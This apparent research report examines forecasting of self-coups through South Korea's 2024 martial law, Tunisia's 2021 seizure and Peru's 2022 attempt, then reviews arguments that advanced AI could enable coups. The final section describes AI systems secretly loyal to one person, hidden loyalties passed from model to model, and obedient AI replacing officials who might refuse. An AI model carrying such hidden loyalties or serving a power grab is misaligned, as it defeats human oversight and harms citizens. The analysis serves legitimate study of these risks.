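A better test would have people and AI systems forecast whether each president approaching a term limit will try to stay in office beyond it. With about 12 such presidents a year and a base rate of 23%, five years would provide about 60 cases, including about 14 attempts to stay. That might be enough to show whether AI systems clearly beat the base rate, but probably not whether they beat skilled people.

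## South Korea's martial law declaration of December 2024

On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in a country that V-Dem had classed as a liberal democracy in its latest report. He lifted it about six hours later. The declaration surprised most South Koreans and their closest ally, the United States, but it was not a clear forecasting failure, because hardly anyone was publishing forecasts of this kind of event.

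### The night of December 3

Yoon, a conservative former prosecutor, had won the 2022 election by the smallest margin in the country's history. The opposition Democratic Party controlled the National Assembly, where it rejected his bills and started impeachment proceedings against members of his government. Under the constitution, a majority of the Assembly can require the president to lift martial law, so the outcome depended on whether its members could meet.

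| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 10:30 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law on television, and soldiers enter the National Election Commission within minutes |
| 11 p.m. | The military's decree takes effect |
| Around midnight | Special forces arrive at the Assembly by helicopter, while police block the gates and some members climb the fence |
| About 1 a.m. | All 190 members present, out of 300, vote to end martial law |
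| About 4:30 a.m. | Yoon announces that he will lift it, and the cabinet approves |

The decree banned rallies, strikes and political activity, including the work of the Assembly and the parties. It also put the media under military control and ordered striking junior doctors back to work within 48 hours.

Yoon had called 11 cabinet members to his office shortly before the broadcast, and none of them stopped him. Several later testified that he told them his decision without asking for their views, as Kim (2026) reports in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*. The interior minister, Lee Sang-min, passed on orders to cut off power and water to critical media outlets, according to JURIST's *South Korea court sentences former minister to prison*.

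The Constitutional Court later found that Yoon had ordered commanders to drag members out of the Assembly, but the troops never did so. The court said the Assembly could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. Replacing soldiers and police with AI systems would weaken the safeguard that their passivity provided.

### Removal and trials

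The Assembly impeached Yoon on December 14. Investigators arrested him in January 2025, after his security service blocked their first attempt. The Constitutional Court removed him from office on April 4, and the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, won the presidency in June. *Former South Korean President Yoon Gets Life Term Over Martial Law Attempt* (Caixin Global, 2026) gives the full timeline.

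Hwang (2026), in *Two years after martial law*, counts ten criminal cases against Yoon. Four are closely connected with martial law.

| Charge | Latest ruling | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Leading an insurrection | Life imprisonment, February 2026 | Appeal verdict due January 26, 2027 |
| Bypassing cabinet members, falsifying the proclamation and resisting arrest | Seven years | Final since July 2026 |
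| Sending drones into North Korea to create a pretext | 23 years, reduced from 30 | Appeals court ruling of December 4, 2026 |
| Lying about his plans for the cabinet meeting | Acquittal | Final since November 2026 |

The Seoul Central District Court convicted Yoon of insurrection because he had sent armed forces to stop the Assembly from working. It did not treat the unlawful declaration as an insurrection in itself. According to Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026), the judges feared that such a rule would deter presidents from using the army in a real emergency. Yoon said he had only meant to warn the nation about an obstructive parliament, but the judges took this as further evidence that he wanted to paralyze it.

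Prosecutors have found it harder to prove what other officials intended. The district court acquitted two defendants because there was too little evidence that they knew of and shared the aim of subverting the constitutional order, according to Just Security. In November 2026 the Supreme Court overturned former prime minister Han Duck-soo's conviction and sent his case back to the appeals court because there was insufficient proof of his intent when he proposed a cabinet meeting, according to EconoTimes' *South Korea's Supreme Court Sends Han's Martial Law Case Back* (2026).

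### When the planning began

If Yoon decided on martial law only a couple of days in advance, even an informant in his office could not have given much warning. Courts have reached different conclusions about when he decided.

The judges in the insurrection trial found that Yoon Suk Yeol had decided on martial law two days before declaring it. They considered it too poorly prepared to have been planned long in advance. In sentencing him, they also took into account that he had tried to limit the use of force, that very few soldiers carried live ammunition and that most of his plans had failed, according to Financial News' *"Insurrection Ringleader" Yoon Suk Yeol Given Life at First Trial* (2026).

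Prosecutors argue that Yoon began planning martial law before October 2023 to monopolize power. Their main evidence is the notebook of former military intelligence commander Noh Sang-won, which lists steps for imposing martial law, politicians to detain and appointments of generals. They say the appointments match those the defense ministry made. The trial judges gave the notebook little weight because they could not tell when Noh had written it (Financial News' *Special Prosecutor on Insurrection* (2026)). They also rejected the claim that Yoon had planned a long-term dictatorship, according to the *Trinidad Tribune*.

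The drone case supports an earlier date. In June 2026 a court found that Yoon had talked about emergency powers in 2023, and that the military sent drones to Pyongyang to create the conditions for martial law. The flights began in October 2024, two months before the declaration (Jang, *Private Use of Military Power and Betrayal of the People"... Strong Rebuke*, 2026). The appeals court shortened Yoon's sentence because it interpreted the crime of "benefiting the enemy" more narrowly, but agreed about the purpose of the flights (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026).

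These findings are compatible if Yoon had wanted a pretext for months but chose the date at the last minute. In that case, a forecaster could in principle have noticed a rising risk in the autumn of 2024 but could not have predicted the day. One sign was public, because North Korea complained about the drones in October, but outsiders could not have known why they had been sent.

### What the record shows before December 2024

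V-Dem's 2023 report presented South Korea as a rare example of a recovering democracy. A year later, V-Dem (2024) listed it among 42 autocratizing countries. The country's score on the Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) had fallen by 0.195 since the decline began. V-Dem attributed the decline to Yoon's measures against members of the previous government and his attacks on gender equality. The report also used South Korea as an example of declining media freedom. It still classified the country as a liberal democracy, but one close enough to the boundary that measurement error could have put it in the wrong class.

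The Korea Times (2024) covered V-Dem's report, and Wang, in *Democracy summit and dispute over autocratization*, urged readers to take its warning seriously. But V-Dem described a gradual decline, and nothing in its account of Yoon suggested that soldiers would enter parliament.

Opposition politicians were much more specific. In August 2024 Kim Min-seok, a senior member of the Democratic Party, said that Yoon was preparing for martial law. He pointed to the choice of Kim Yong-hyun as defense minister and to the alumni of Yoon's high school in other key security posts. Lee Jae-myung raised the subject in September. The president's office dismissed the claim as baseless. Kim Yong-hyun, who is now appealing a 30-year sentence for his part in the declaration, asked at his confirmation hearing who would accept martial law in today's South Korea and whether the army would obey.

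| Source | What it offered before the event | Could it have covered this event? |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's annual report | A warning of democratic decline | Only indirectly |
| V-Dem's PART model | Risk estimates up to 2023 | Only if the country also dropped a class |
| CoupCast | Monthly estimates up to August 2021 | No, because the leader stays in office |
| Djuve's model | No public country forecasts | Only if the self-coup ended the regime |
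| Prediction markets | Apparently no question on martial law | Yes, if someone had asked |
| Opposition politicians | A specific warning, without a probability | Yes |

No public intelligence assessment appears to have predicted the declaration. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, said afterwards that his government had learned of it from television. His account does not rule out a secret warning, but the United States has about 28,500 troops in South Korea and had good reason to watch for warning signs.

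### Which kind of failure it was

Forecasters could have failed in three ways: by never trying to predict such an event, by giving it a very low probability, or by ignoring good warnings.

The first fits the record best. No public model was forecasting attempted self-coups in 2024, and even Djuve's model would have left out a failed one.

Nobody appears to have published a probability for 2024 that could be called too low, so there is no evidence that forecasters underestimated the risk. PART came closest, since V-Dem moved South Korea down a class in its data for 2024. But PART's public forecasts ended a year too early, so even a high estimate for South Korea would have counted as a false alarm. Someone could rerun the model on data from early 2024, but a high estimate might only reflect how close the country was to the boundary between classes.

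The third explanation is partly right. The opposition gave a specific warning about three months in advance and named some of the right people. Most observers discounted it, with some reason, because opposition parties have an incentive to accuse a president of planning a dictatorship. Suppose the risk of a self-coup attempt in a given year is 1%, and the opposition warns of one in half of the cases where an attempt follows and in a tenth of the cases where none does. A warning would then raise the estimated risk to about 5%. A forecaster who took the warning seriously should have paid closer attention but still expected no attempt.

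V-Dem's list of 42 countries was a weaker signal. If South Korea was the only one whose leader attempted a self-coup in 2024, treating the list as a forecast of self-coups would have produced 41 false alarms. It would also have missed the Kuwaiti emir's takeover that May, since Kuwait was not on the list.

A model designed for gradual takeovers might even have rated South Korea as lower risk because Yoon lacked a legislative majority. Orbán and Bukele had large majorities and could change the rules legally. Yoon could not, and his conflict with the Assembly was his motive for using force. Lacking a majority can therefore lower the risk of executive aggrandizement while raising the risk of a self-coup, which is a good reason to model the two separately.

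### Whether a low probability would have been wrong

Goldsmith's data imply an average self-coup risk of about 1.5% a year. Most people would have put South Korea's risk well below that because it was rich and had been a democracy since the late 1980s, and the martial law declaration does not refute such an estimate. V-Dem counted 32 liberal democracies at the end of 2023. If each had only a 0.2% annual risk of an attempt, the chance of at least one attempt in ten years would still be 47%.

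A single event still provides some evidence. Suppose one forecaster had given South Korea a 0.5% chance of an attempt that year and another had given it 5%. Judged on South Korea alone, the outcome favors the second forecaster by 10 to 1. But if both had given the same probabilities to 39 similar countries where nothing happened, the advantage shrinks to about 1.6 to 1, because the second forecaster expected two attempts across the 40 countries and the first expected 0.2. Judging forecasters only on a country chosen because an attempt happened there makes those who gave low probabilities look much worse than they were.

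South Korea's democracy survived, which also fits Treisman's view that rich democracies rarely break down. Wealth and long experience of democracy may protect a country by making self-coup attempts fail as well as by preventing them. A forecaster could therefore have been right to give breakdown a very low probability but wrong to give an attempt the same probability.

### How datasets have recorded it

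Within weeks of the declaration, Chin and Wright counted it as a self-coup, but most other lists end before 2024 or exclude attempts by sitting leaders. Training data built only from those lists would therefore omit it.

The annual indices differ on how much the declaration damaged South Korean democracy. The Economist Intelligence Unit lowered the country's score from 8.09 to 7.75 out of 10, the lowest since its index began in 2006, and now calls it a "flawed democracy" (Kim (2025), in *Korea's democracy rated 'flawed' after martial law*). Asia Business Daily reports that the whole fall came from two of the five categories, the functioning of government and political culture, and that the Unit blamed martial law and the deadlock that followed.

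V-Dem's scores give a more confusing picture.

| Year scored | LDI | World rank | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.73 | 28th | Liberal democracy |
| 2023 | 0.60 | 47th | Liberal democracy |
| 2024 | 0.63 | 41st | Electoral democracy |

The LDI therefore appears to have risen in the year of the self-coup attempt, even though South Korea fell one class in V-Dem's classification (Asia Business Daily, *International Assessments of South Korean Democracy* and *South Korea Is Not Liberal Democracy... Rated 'Authoritarian' for 2 Consecutive Years* (2025)). This is possible because a liberal democracy must also meet separate standards, for example on access to justice. The rise may not be real, since the scores come from different releases and V-Dem revises earlier years. Either way, the scores show no sign of a steep fall. The attempt lasted only six hours of the year, and the Assembly's successful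 vote was evidence that the legislature could still check the president.

According to V-Dem, South Korea's score then improved significantly in 2025, and the country left the list of autocratizers. A user looking only at the LDI would see a sharp fall in 2023 and then a recovery, with little sign that the most dangerous moment came in between.

A modeller forecasting the onset of episodes would also normally drop the year of the declaration from the sample. V-Dem (2025) dates the first year of South Korea's decline to 2022, when Yoon took office, so the declaration came in the third year of an episode that had already begun.

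## Tunisia's 2021 seizure of power and Peru's failed attempt in 2022

Kais Saied of Tunisia and Pedro Castillo of Peru, both elected presidents, tried to shut down legislatures that opposed them less than a year and a half apart. Saied succeeded and won a second term in 2024, while Castillo lost office within a few hours and is now in prison. Like Yoon in South Korea, neither had a majority in parliament, so the lack of one cannot by itself explain why Saied succeeded.

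### Tunisia, 2021 to 2025

Saied, a former law lecturer with no party, won 73% of the runoff vote in 2019. He shared power with a prime minister who answered to parliament, and by early 2021 the two were in open conflict. In January Saied refused to swear in new ministers, and in April he claimed command of the police as well as the army.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 25, 2021 | After protests over the economy and the pandemic, Saied dismisses the prime minister and suspends parliament for 30 days, and soldiers close the building |
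| August 24, 2021 | He extends the suspension indefinitely |
| September 22, 2021 | He suspends most of the constitution and begins to rule by decree |
| February 2022 | He replaces the council that oversees judges |
| March 30, 2022 | He dissolves parliament after more than half of its members meet online and vote to cancel his decrees |
| June 1, 2022 | He dismisses 57 judges |
| July 25, 2022 | Voters approve his new constitution by 95%, on a turnout of about 30% |
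| December 17, 2022 | About 11% of voters take part in the election of a much weaker parliament |

Saied justified the first step with Article 80 of the constitution, which gave the president emergency powers in the face of imminent danger. But the same article required parliament to stay in session during the emergency, so suspending parliament was illegal on a plain reading. Only the Constitutional Court could have ruled on whether the emergency should continue, and it did not exist because parliament had failed for years to agree on its judges. In the spring of 2021 Saied had blocked a law that would have made it easier to appoint them.

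Most of the repression came later. A September 2022 decree made spreading "false news" punishable by up to five years in prison. In February 2023 police began arresting prominent critics, and in April they arrested Rached Ghannouchi, the speaker of the dissolved parliament. Saied won the 2024 election with 91% of the vote while one of his two opponents was in jail. In 2025 courts convicted dozens of politicians, lawyers and businesspeople of conspiring against the state, and in November an appeals court imposed sentences of up to 45 years.

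### Peru, December 7, 2022

Castillo, a rural schoolteacher and union leader, had won the 2021 election by about 44,000 votes. His party took 37 of the 130 seats in Congress. By December 2022 he faced a third impeachment attempt, according to ICTJ's *Former Peru President Pedro Castillo Sentenced to 11.5 Years in Prison* (2025). Congress had scheduled the vote for December 7.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
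| 11:40 a.m. | Castillo announces on television that he is dissolving Congress, ruling by decree, imposing a curfew and reorganizing the justice system |
| About 11:45 a.m. | Police begin to block the entrances to Congress |
| Over the next two hours | Several ministers resign, and the armed forces and police jointly declare that they will not support an unconstitutional act |
| Early afternoon | Congress removes Castillo by 101 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions, and his own police escort detains him on the way to the Mexican embassy |
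| Afternoon | Vice president Dina Boluarte takes office |

According to the prosecution's account, which Corte Suprema's *Recurso Apelación N.º 370-2025/Suprema* (2026) summarizes, Castillo telephoned the head of the national police right after the speech and told him to close Congress, remove everyone inside and move against the attorney general. The police chief asked why. Meanwhile, another general ordered officers to keep people out of Congress, and they turned away two of its members. If this account is accurate, part of the police briefly followed the plan, and the attempt failed because nobody took the next step.

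### The court rulings

In November 2025 a chamber of Peru's Supreme Court called Castillo's announcement "a clear usurpation of power" and sentenced him to 11 years, 5 months and 15 days in prison, according to Peru Reports' *Peru’s Supreme Court sentences former President Pedro Castillo to over 11 years* (2025). Prosecutors had asked for 34 years. The judges found that his prime minister, Betssy Chávez, and his adviser Aníbal Torres had helped write the speech. They acquitted Castillo of abuse of power and disturbing public order, as Channels TV reported. Counting time already served, his sentence ends in May 2034, according to Andina's *Peru* (2025).

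The conviction is not final. Castillo's appeal reached the Supreme Court's permanent criminal chamber in January 2026, but the chamber canceled a session planned for September after a judge's recusal (Crónica Viva, *Pedro Castillo pide declarar ante la Corte Suprema*, 2026). In July the Constitutional Court had refused to annul the trial, saying it does not judge criminal guilt (Vega, *Pedro Castillo*, 2026), and in August Castillo lost several habeas corpus petitions (Vega Lavado, *Pedro Castillo seguirá preso tras el rechazo de recursos*, 2026). The Supreme Court accepted the appeals for review in October (Gestión, *Admiten a trámite apelación de Pedro Castillo contra condena*, 2026).

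The main legal question is whether the judges convicted Castillo of the right crime. Prosecutors accused him of rebellion, and his lawyers replied that rebellion requires an armed uprising (Tribunal Constitucional, *EXP. N.º 05270-2025-PHC/TC*). The judges instead convicted him of conspiracy to commit rebellion. The appeal judges have asked prosecutors when, and on what grounds, they stopped investigating the conspiracy charge. In *Sala Penal de la Suprema anularía la condena de cárcel al expresidente* (2026), Romero Calle expects them to annul the conviction and order a new trial. The court had not ruled by November 9 (The Rio Times, *Peru Court Reportedly May Void Coup Verdict*, 2026), and nine days later Correo's *PJ demora apelación de caso golpe de Estado* (2026) reported that the appeal hearing was delayed.

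Annulling the conviction would not change what happened on December 7, so a dataset should still include the event. A forecasting question that depends on a conviction is less reliable, because an annulment could change its answer and news reports already disagree about the crime. *Peru ex-President Castillo sentenced for rebellion* (Oelofse, 2025) reports it as rebellion, while Andina reports it as conspiracy.

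### Why Saied succeeded and Castillo failed

Researchers usually explain the success or failure of a self-coup by seven conditions.

| Condition | Tunisia, 2021 | Peru, 2022 | Measurable beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support from the security forces | Soldiers closed parliament | Commanders refused within about two hours | Only weak signs |
| The president's popularity | High | About 30% approval | Yes |
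| Standing of parliament | Very low | Very low, about 10% approval | Yes |
| Preparation | Someone had leaked a similar plan two months earlier | A speech, but no agreement with the army | Rarely |
| Legal cover | A vague emergency article and no court to interpret it | An unmet legal condition and a working Constitutional Court | Yes |
| Opposition unity | Parties disagreed about the suspension | More than three-quarters of Congress voted to remove him | Partly |
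| Foreign reaction | Cautious | The United States quickly rejected the move | Only on the day |

Both legislatures were deeply unpopular, so public opinion of parliament does not explain why Tunisia's seizure of power succeeded and Peru's failed. In a survey soon after the attempt, 44% of Peruvians approved of Castillo's decision to dissolve Congress, well above his own approval rating. A president may be tempted to close an unpopular legislature, but its unpopularity does not guarantee that others will carry out the order.

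The security forces had the most direct effect on both outcomes. Saied announced his decision alongside senior officers, and within hours soldiers stopped Ghannouchi at the gates of parliament. Castillo had changed his defense minister that same week and had nobody to enforce his decree. This fits Zhu's view that control over state institutions matters most.

The army's decision also depends partly on the president's popularity, legal cover and preparation. A general who expects the attempt to fail has a strong reason to refuse, because joining it could mean prison. In Peru, ministers resigned on live television and the head of the Constitutional Court called the announcement a coup, so each officer could see that others were refusing. In Tunisia, the prime minister announced the next day that he would hand over power, which made resistance look pointless. A model that treats the army's decision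 and the other three conditions as separate causes would therefore count some of the same influence twice.

In 1992 Peru's President Alberto Fujimori closed Congress with the army's help, and his approval rose to about 80%. President Martín Vizcarra, who was fairly popular, dissolved Congress in September 2019. The constitution allows this if Congress has refused confidence in two cabinets, and Vizcarra argued that it had in effect done so. The armed forces and police publicly backed him, and the Constitutional Court later upheld his decision. Three years later the same institutions refused to support Castillo, who could claim at most one refusal of confidence, and even that was disputed. Peru's income and its constitutional rules for dissolving Congress had hardly changed since 2019, so a model based on national conditions could not have distinguished Vizcarra's prospects from Castillo's.

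Popularity is easy to measure, but forecasters can use only polls taken before the event. In a poll taken in the days after July 25, 87% of Tunisians supported Saied's measures. Some of that support may have come from his success or people's reluctance to criticize a president who had just taken control.

Opposition unity is even harder to measure in advance because the attempt can create it. In March 2022 only 55 members of Congress had voted to remove Castillo, far short of the 87 required. He might well have survived the third vote too, but within hours of his speech 101 members voted to remove him. A forecaster counting votes on December 6 would have thought the opposition too divided to do so. Saied's opponents stayed divided for much longer. Many disliked Ennahda, Ghannouchi's Islamist party, more than they feared the president, and the main opposition alliance did not form until the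 spring of 2022.

Evidence of planning rarely becomes public, but in Tunisia some did. In May 2021 the news site Middle East Eye published a leaked memo that proposed using Article 80 to concentrate power in the presidency. Saied acknowledged receiving it but said he could not be blamed for other people's advice. The memo, his claim to command the police and the lack of a constitutional court should together have raised any estimate of the risk well above the average for all countries, although the memo did not prove that he would act. There was some evidence in the other direction in Peru, where a dismissed army chief accused Castillo's government in late 2021 of pressing him to promote its favorites, a sign that its relations with senior officers were poor.

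Foreign reaction probably mattered less in Peru, because Castillo had lost before other governments could do much. In Tunisia it may have affected later events. Western governments urged Saied to restore parliament but mostly avoided the word "coup", and in 2023 the European Union signed an agreement with him that included money for controlling migration. Nobody can know whether firmer pressure would have made him reverse course.

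### What two cases cannot establish

Saied and Castillo differed on almost every condition, so comparing them cannot show which condition was decisive. Saied might have succeeded with less popularity or with a working Constitutional Court, and Castillo might have failed even with better preparation. To separate the effect of popularity from that of army support, researchers would need cases in which a popular president lacked the army's support or an unpopular one had it.

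Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, since one success in two attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. Zhu's much larger sample is a better starting point, though it is weak evidence about presidents who send soldiers or police to close parliament.

Both presidents attempted to seize power, so the comparison also provides no direct evidence on what makes an attempt likely. That would require data on presidents who faced hostile legislatures and made no attempt. Peru has at least one clear example in Vizcarra, who left office without trying to stop his removal by Congress in November 2020.

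Castillo's low approval made success unlikely, but the threat of removal gave him a reason to try anyway. A model that uses popularity to predict only successful self-coups may rate unpopular presidents as low risk and miss attempts like his.

### What the indices and models showed

A year before each event, two widely used indices gave little reason to single out either country.

| Index | Tunisia, 2020 | Tunisia, 2021 | Peru, 2021 | Peru, 2022 |
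|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom House (0 to 100) | 71, free | 64, partly free | 72, free | 70, partly free |
| Economist Intelligence Unit (0 to 10) | 6.59, flawed democracy | 5.99, hybrid regime | 6.09, flawed democracy | 5.92, hybrid regime |

The scores correctly described Tunisia and Peru as imperfect democracies, but dozens of other countries had similar scores. Each country also dropped a category on both indices in the year of the attempt, even though Saied succeeded and Castillo failed, so a modeller who used those categories as the outcome would code the two cases identically. The size of the fall distinguishes them better, since Tunisia's Freedom House score fell by seven points and Peru's by two.

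The published forecasting models would have been little help. CoupCast did not cover self-coups. V-Dem's PART model included Peru in its forecast for 2022 and 2023, but it estimated only the risk of a fall in regime class. Nord and colleagues still count Peru as a democracy in 2025, so a high risk estimate for Peru would probably have counted as a false alarm, even though the president tried to close Congress within the forecast period.

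Because V-Dem lags its inputs, its forecast for 2022 and 2023 used data from 2021, when Saied had already suspended Tunisia's parliament. A high estimate for Tunisia in that forecast would have shown that the model could detect a takeover under way. A warning would have had to appear in the previous year's forecast, which used data from 2020.

### Tunisia's fall comes a year late

The same problem affects the outcome that modellers try to predict. V-Dem dates Tunisia's steep fall on the Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) to 2022, the year after Saied seized power.

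V-Dem lists five other falls steeper than the US decline of 2025. All five followed military coups, and V-Dem places each in the year of the coup, even Thailand's in 2006, when soldiers took power in September, later in the year than Saied did. Timing within the year alone does not explain Tunisia's delay. A more likely reason is that a junta usually removes the government and parliament at once, while Saied took a year and a half. At the end of 2021, parliament was suspended but still legally existed, and most judges still had their posts. Tunisia also held no national election in 2021, so many of V-Dem's election scores stayed fixed.

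The list includes only declines larger than 0.18, so the index may still have fallen considerably in 2021. But anyone who defines a takeover as a very large one-year fall will date this one to 2022. Like a late onset label, that date penalizes an analyst who warned of the danger in January 2021. By January 2022, an analyst could predict that year's fall simply by reading the news.

Forecasters can avoid this by dating the event to July 25, 2021, and using the index only to measure the damage. If they need to forecast an annual index, a horizon of two or three years is safer than one. They should also discard any input recorded after the event, because otherwise they would be using the suspension of parliament to predict its own consequences.

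Tunisia, like Russia and Turkey, also shows that a country's absence from a list of current autocratizers does not mean its democracy has recovered. V-Dem does not include Tunisia among the 44 countries it counts as autocratizing in 2025, or among the 11 that left the list that year, even though the mass conspiracy trial took place in 2025.

### Peru's decline has more than one author

The index does record a decline in Peru, but it is easy to blame the wrong people for it. Nord and colleagues find that the decline began in 2021 and reached a total of 0.200 on the LDI by 2025. They attribute it to losses in freedom of association, freedom of expression and accountability.

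Matching V-Dem's episodes with a list of self-coups can mislead a modeller who is looking for declines caused by leaders. Peru would match because President Castillo attempted a self-coup in the second year of its episode, but he was in power for only a small part of that episode, and his attempt failed.

Events after Castillo's fall support the view, which Nord and colleagues cite, that Congress is responsible for the decline. In 2024 Congress barred from public office two members of the board that appoints and disciplines judges, and passed a law that made organized crime harder to investigate. It removed Boluarte in October 2025. Her government shares the blame, since security forces killed dozens of people in the protests that followed Castillo's arrest.

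Matching by date alone would therefore add a false case of a successful takeover to the training data. It might also train a model to treat weak, unpopular presidents as the main danger in countries like Peru, where a legislature that can remove presidents has since done more lasting damage. A better dataset would record a failed self-coup on December 7, 2022. For each year of the decline, it would separately code who held power and who weakened which institution.

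## Why advanced AI might favour sitting leaders, and what that does to forecasts

Presidents in Lima and Seoul failed to shut down their legislatures partly because police and soldiers refused orders or carried them out half-heartedly. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of people who might refuse.

No leader is known to have seized power this way, so the argument rests on reasoning about future AI and on comparisons with older power grabs. A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, provides some direct evidence on the narrower question of who sets limits on a government's use of AI.

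### The argument

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse an order, resign or leak a plan. Davidson, of the research organization Forethought, and his colleagues describe three ways AI could help someone seize power if it outperformed the best human experts at planning, hacking and weapons design, and could control robots that replace soldiers. They wrote in April 2025 that these abilities were far beyond those of existing systems.

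First, a leader could replace staff with AI systems that openly obey one person. A president who commands the armed forces has a legitimate reason to want military AI to follow presidential orders. This becomes dangerous if the AI's designers never decide what it should do when an order is illegal.

Second, AI systems could have hidden loyalties. The head of an AI company could tell its AI systems to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successor, and so on until a loyal model controlled military equipment. Researchers have already built models with hidden aims, but Davidson and colleagues said in 2025 that this deception was basic and easy to discover.

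Third, a few people could have sole access to the strongest AI and use it to plan strategy, find legal loopholes or hack the armed forces. A mild version of this already exists. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic briefed senior US officials on its Mythos model before anyone outside the company could use it. Anthropic later gave government partners access for defensive cybersecurity work.

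A leader could benefit from AI long before robots replace soldiers. Governments leave many legal powers unused because they lack staff, and cheap AI labor would make it easier to investigate every opponent's taxes. Revenue from taxing AI companies could also make a government less dependent on its citizens, much as oil revenue did for Hugo Chávez's government.

Davidson calls the leader-driven version an "executive coup" and uses the term to mean a self-coup. But his main example is Venezuela, where the process took years and included many legal steps, so his argument covers takeovers by sitting leaders in general.

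### Whether sitting leaders are the likeliest to try

Davidson and colleagues name three groups who might use AI to seize power.

| Who | Main advantage | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of state | Legal authority over the armed forces, officials and government purchases | Courts, legislators and suppliers can object |
| Leaders of AI companies | Technical control and first access to new models | No legal authority, and they need others to deploy their AI |
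| Military officials | Direct command of weapons | Little legitimacy, and a democratic tradition of obeying civilians |

In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that mature democracies resist military coups well but executive coups less well. He expects AI to widen this gap by giving leaders a strategic advantage and reducing the number of people they need to persuade. Svolik's finding that older democracies are safer from coups, but not clearly safer from takeovers by sitting leaders, supports his claim about mature democracies. It does not show that AI will help presidents more than it helps anyone else.

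The 2025 report does not rank the three groups overall, but it names company leaders as the greatest risk for hidden loyalties. A sitting leader still seems the most likely to attempt to seize power, because AI that openly obeys the leader would be enough. A company leader would have to hide a model's loyalty from testers and then wait for a government to deploy it. This is a judgment, since there is no record of attempts by company leaders from which to calculate a base rate, and it could change if one company moved far ahead of the others.

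### How much refusals matter

Suppose a president needs five officials to cooperate in closing parliament, and each independently has a 70% chance of doing so. The attempt succeeds with probability $0.7^5$, or 17%. If AI replaces three of the officials and always obeys, the probability rises to $0.7^2$, or 49%. More leaders would also try if the odds were better. If the number of attempts doubled, successful takeovers would be almost six times as common.

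Real officials don't decide independently. Davidson cites Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mainly want to be on the winning side, so each watches what the others seem to be doing. The decisions of copies of a single AI model would be even more closely linked. If five copies replaced all five officials, and the model had a 70% chance of obeying, the copies would all obey or all refuse, so the attempt would succeed 70% of the time. A model that reliably refused would block every attempt. The result would depend heavily on one design decision, which outsiders might never see.

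A leader may not need most of the armed forces. Davidson argues that 10% of military AI systems would be enough if they were secretly loyal to the leader and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

### Three objections

AI would give a sitting leader less of an advantage if courts, legislators and rival agencies had similar systems. Davidson and colleagues think a takeover would then remain hard, so they recommend sharing access. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys services for the US government, to supply Claude to all three branches. But the GSA answers to the president, and when Donald Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, it announced that it would immediately suspend them on its shared platform. Courts and legislators would have more secure access if they had their own contracts.

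Another objection is that governments adopt AI slowly and visibly, which gives opponents time to react. Anthropic's security clearance, for example, took 18 months, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. However, a war or other crisis could shorten these checks. A leader also would not have to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions.

The third objection is that designers can train AI to follow the law. That could make a sudden self-coup harder, since an AI system has no career to protect and cannot be bribed. Such training would do much less to prevent executive aggrandizement, which is mostly legal. In El Salvador, Nayib Bukele's allies replaced the constitutional judges, and the new judges allowed him to run again. An AI system that followed court rulings would have accepted his candidacy.

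### Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI companies might also refuse to give a leader what he wants. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from military business, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. Trump then told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth applied the label under two laws.

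The government argues that elected leaders should decide how the military operates. Hegseth warned that restricted models could shut down during an operation. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, says a supplier cannot reasonably expect "a private veto over lawful operations".

Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. According to *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*, Anthropic's head of policy testified that the company had offered contract language disclaiming any right to veto lawful military decisions.

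Two federal courts reached different results.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| April 8 | Appeals court in Washington | Leaves the label in place while the case continues |
| August 27 | District court in San Francisco | Strikes down the label under one law, along with Trump's government-wide ban |
| September 25 | Appeals court in Washington | Upholds the label under a broader law, by two votes to one |

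In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it. She noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after declaring the company a threat. In Washington, the majority held that the broader law required no hostile motive (CCIA, *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree because it has reversed several panel rulings that favored the executive since 2018.

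The dispute is evidence about how much a company can restrain a government, but it doesn't indicate an attempted takeover. The Pentagon asked for lawful uses, and the courts did not find that it planned to use Claude against political opponents.

Davidson and colleagues had recommended contract terms as a safeguard, partly because governments cannot change them unilaterally. Anthropic's terms did stay as they were, but the Pentagon could penalize the company and buy from someone else. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised its concerns, and Judge Lin accepted that he was free to choose among them. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not guarantee limits on military AI, because a refusal works only if every capable supplier refuses. Karen Henderson, the dissenting judge in Washington, warned that Anthropic's replacement could face the same threat.

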